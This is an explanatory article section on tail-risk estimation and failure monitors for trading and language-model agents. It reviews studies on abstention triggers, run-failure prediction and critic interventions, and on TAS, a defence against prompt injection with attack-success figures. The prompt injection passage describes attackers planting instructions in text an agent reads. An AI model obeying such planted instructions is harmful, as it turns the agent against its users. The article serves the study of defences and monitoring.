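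Stopping trading is also not a safe fallback for a hedging agent, because the bank still owns the options. In Cherrat and colleagues' simulated problem, the 10% CVaR was −5.98 with delta hedging and −10.45 with no hedging. An alarm that stopped all trading could therefore increase tail losses.

Switching to ordinary delta hedging would usually be safer, but even this could make things worse. In the S&P 500 test, the learned agent had its biggest advantage in volatile, falling markets, which is when an accurate tail alarm would be most likely to go off. Delta hedging had a tail loss of 201.9 in those markets, compared with 184.0 for the agent. Before connecting an alarm to a fallback, the bank would need to compare how the two hedges perform from the moment the alarm goes off.

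## Do these methods carry over to language-model agents?

A hedging agent's return is an amount of money, so a bad result can be a small loss or a ruinous one. A language model's return is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the lower tail of its return distribution adds little information beyond the probability of failure. Most warning systems for language models predict that probability instead of a return distribution.

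### One reward at the end

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt and the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is zero until the answer is complete. For an agent that uses tools, an action can be a whole command, such as running a program or sending an email. The state then also includes the files and accounts the agent has changed, some of which it can't see.

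The reward comes at the end because that is when a computer can check the work. A finished program passes or fails its tests, but a half-written one has no obvious score. Partial answers can also be misleading, since a model may reach the right answer and then change it.

Without discounting, the return is just this final reward. If the probability of success is p, everything else about the return distribution follows from it:

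mean = p

variance = p(1 − p)

CVaR_α = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α)

As with the intensive-care patients, the tail provides no information beyond an accurate mean, and the 10% CVaR is 0 for any agent that succeeds at most 90% of the time. The variance is no better as a warning, because it is the same for a success rate of 10% as for one of 90%.

A tail estimate becomes useful when failures differ in severity. Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug in two ways. The first works 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The second works 95% of the time, does nothing 4% of the time, and deletes an important file 1% of the time. The second is better if outcomes are scored only as pass or fail. If success scores 1, doing nothing scores 0, and the deletion scores −4, the second still has the higher mean, 0.91 compared with 0.90, but its 5% CVaR is −0.8, compared with 0 for the first. This works only if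 the designer's reward penalizes the deletion, because a critic can't predict a harm that the reward leaves out.

### A quantile critic used for training

Some researchers train language models with distributional critics. Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) designed *DVPO* to cope with training rewards that are often wrong. Its critic has three sets of outputs, each predicting 200 quantiles of the return at every token, and the method averages the three sets. It then calculates an *advantage* at each quantile level, which measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted, and updates the language model with the average of the 200 advantages. The calculation only adds, subtracts and multiplies by constants, so averaging the quantiles first would give the same result. The shape of the distribution therefore affects the language model only indirectly, through the critic's training.

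That training deliberately narrows the lower tail. It penalizes the critic when its worst 10% of quantiles are more spread out than the target's, but not when they are less spread out. Zhu and colleagues do this to reduce the influence of noisy negative rewards. A critic trained this way would be a poor choice for an alarm, which has to detect rare bad outcomes.

In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model learned from maths problems, using the majority vote among its own attempts as the answer labels. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 34.6% to 39.7%. With PPO, a standard method that uses an ordinary critic, accuracy reached 34.7%. They measured accuracy and task completion, but don't report testing whether the predicted quantiles matched actual returns or could serve as warnings.

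*DFPO* (2026) uses a distributional critic to calculate advantages during training, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a language model to take its level of caution as an input. Some training methods leave no critic for a monitor to reuse because they don't use one, although *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that methods with a critic need less data to learn.

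### Stopping an answer that is going badly

Davidov and colleagues use a learned value as an abstention trigger:

1. The language model answers many problems, and a checker marks each final answer right or wrong.
2. A small network reads the model's internal state at every token and learns to predict that mark.
3. In use, the model stops and gives no answer as soon as the prediction falls below a threshold.

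The network learns from final results instead of its own predictions, so it avoids the bootstrapping that Prasad suspected of causing errors in game-playing critics. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, stopping in this way greatly improved the accuracy of the answers that remained:

| Model | Accuracy, answering everything | Accuracy, abstaining on 90% | Best alternative, abstaining on 90% |
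|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 43% | 91% | 75% |

The alternatives decided whether to abstain either before the answer began or at one fixed point. On easier school problems, accuracy rose from 87–88% to 92% when the models abstained on 10% of problems, and to 99% when they abstained on 90%.

Abstaining this often also discards many correct answers. Out of 1,000 competition problems, Phi-3 would get 64 right instead of 160. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer 0, and handing the problem over r. For Phi-3, abstaining on 90% of problems is better than answering everything only if 0.9r + 0.064 is more than 0.16, so r must be above 0.11. For Qwen2.5-Math, which loses more correct answers by abstaining, r must be above 0.38.

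The threshold is a quantile of the predicted values on held-out problems, so only the ranking of the predictions matters, as with alarm thresholds taken from successful runs. The actual abstention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. Stopping at a fixed 40% chance of success would require calibrated predictions, and Davidov and colleagues found some miscalibration in every setting.

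Even with perfect predictions, this rule can stop too soon. Suppose handing over is worth 0.4 and the chance of success is now 0.3, but the next step will show whether that chance is 0.9 (with probability 0.25) or 0.1 (with probability 0.75). Stopping now is worth 0.4. Taking one more step, then handing over only if the chance is 0.1, gives an expected 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.525. The current success probability doesn't show how much the next step might reveal, so a better trigger would have to predict that too.

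### A hard task or a bad run?

Failure predictions can be accurate because they reflect how hard the task is, even if they contain no information about how the current attempt is going. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent solved the first in nine of ten attempts and the second in one of ten. Scoring each attempt by its task's failure rate gives an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but 0.50 within either task.

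They measured this using repeated runs of the same agent on the same task. Early in a run, monitors had a within-task AUC of only 0.50–0.55. Stopping runs early saved enough computation to be worthwhile only when the AUC was about 0.84–0.93. The signals were stronger later in a run and for weaker agents, so results from older models may overstate how well such monitors would work on the best current ones.

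Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found a similar result with seven more recent models on 500 software issues. Predictors based on the agent's actions had an AUC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how many other models had failed the issue reached 0.92. Adding the actions to a predictor that already used the issue's difficulty and the model's identity produced no measurable improvement.

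A second attempt can succeed where a bad run failed, but an issue beyond the model's ability needs a person or a stronger model. In a separate set of repeated runs by two older models, 42% of the variation in outcomes was between attempts by the same model at the same issue. Many failures were therefore worth retrying, but the alarms mostly flagged hard issues, where a retry is less likely to work.

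### Accurate prediction without prevention

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested whether acting on an accurate failure prediction makes agents more successful. They trained a small language model as a critic on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, labelling each step by whether the run eventually succeeded. On new tasks, the critic's AUC was 0.94. That figure pools 1,372 steps from only 21 tasks, so it may partly reflect differences in difficulty between the tasks.

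When the critic put the probability of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to what the agent read. It could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. The table shows success rates on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. For each agent, it gives the best of four versions of the intervention:

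| Agent | HotPotQA, alone | HotPotQA, with critic | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 percentage points on HotPotQA. On GAIA, a set of harder tasks for general assistants, no version helped any agent. The clearest gain was 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, where it nearly always failed without help.

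Most of the harm seems to have come from interrupting the agent at all. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 49% of the time when interrupted at random moments as often as the critic would have interrupted it, compared with 51% with the critic at the same 60% threshold. Nearly all the runs that intervention spoiled were interrupted in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. The agent often abandoned a correct answer and started an unnecessary search.

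Vasudev and colleagues weigh rescued runs against spoiled ones, as in the worked example for robots. They call the share of failing runs rescued the recovery rate and the share of successful runs spoiled the disruption rate. Intervening raises the success rate only if

failure rate > disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate)

The paper recommends estimating these rates on about 50 tasks before deployment. For Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, the recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate 56%, so the failure rate had to exceed 82% for the intervention to help. It was 89%, and the intervention did help in the full test. But an agent that fails 89% of the time succeeds on only about five of 50 tasks, so the estimated disruption rate is very rough.

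A better critic would have helped only a little. On HotPotQA, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would have added 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11 points for the same agents. RESCUE also measured the effect of interventions directly, but for robots.

### A tail limit on each step

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a tail alarm. It describes TAS, a system that protects agents from attacks such as *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts harmful instructions into text that the agent reads. Each run has a risk budget of 20. Before a step, TAS samples 200 possible outputs, assigns each a cost, and takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5%. If this average exceeds the remaining budget, TAS rejects the action and lets the agent choose another. After three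 failed retries, it ends the run with a safe reply.

The costs come from hand-written rules combined with a risk score from another language model, GPT-5 mini. The rules check for words such as "delete" or "payment", private data and outside addresses. A critical, irreversible action involving an outside address costs at least 12 × 2.2 × 1.8 = 47.5 under the rules, more than twice the whole budget. A harmless read costs 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so 50 of them would use up the budget. These numbers reflect the designers' judgement, and TAS doesn't learn them from observed harm.

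TAS also has no learned critic. It estimates the tail of the next step's cost, so it can't predict when a low-cost step will lead to a high-cost one later. The shared budget tracks past costs, like the running total that Tetteh and Fleming's robots needed, but it doesn't predict future ones.

On one benchmark, TAS reduced the success rate of direct attacks on GPT-5.2 from 69.8% with no defence to 48.4%. When a plain average replaced the tail estimate, the rate was 77.8%. This difference may not show that the tail matters, because an average is never higher than the tail estimate and so blocks fewer actions with the same budget. The attacks also succeeded more often with the average than with no defence, so the two versions probably differed in some other way.

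On AgentDojo, another benchmark, TAS reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o from 47.5% to 3.9%. Pan and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 36.68% and a false-negative rate of 3.93% for this test. But the false-positive rate is exactly the share of tasks that the agent didn't complete, and an agent with no defence scores 43.26% by the same measure. This rate therefore doesn't measure how often TAS blocked harmless actions.

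### What a proper test would need

Checking a predicted tail requires many runs from the same state. An engineer can copy a coding agent's files and restart it, but can't unsend an email or return a live website to an earlier state. Public results often include only one attempt per model and task. Even ten attempts would have about a 90% chance of missing an outcome that happens 1% of the time.

Researchers would also need to agree on how bad each rare harm is. One team might treat a leaked password as worse than a deleted database, while another might do the opposite. To find a quantile, they only need to agree on how to rank outcomes, but to calculate CVaR they also need to agree on numbers for how much worse each outcome is. Otherwise, two teams could calculate different CVaRs from identical runs.

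Severe outcomes are also too rare for ordinary sampling to produce many. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) searches for prompts that lead to increasingly severe behaviour while tracking how likely those prompts are. If each round of such a search kept the worst tenth of cases and generated new ones like them, three rounds would reach behaviour that occurs once in a thousand prompts. The method studies single responses. Extending it to an agent's actions would require copying the agent's environment partway through a run, which is easiest in a sandbox, where the worst actions do no real damage.
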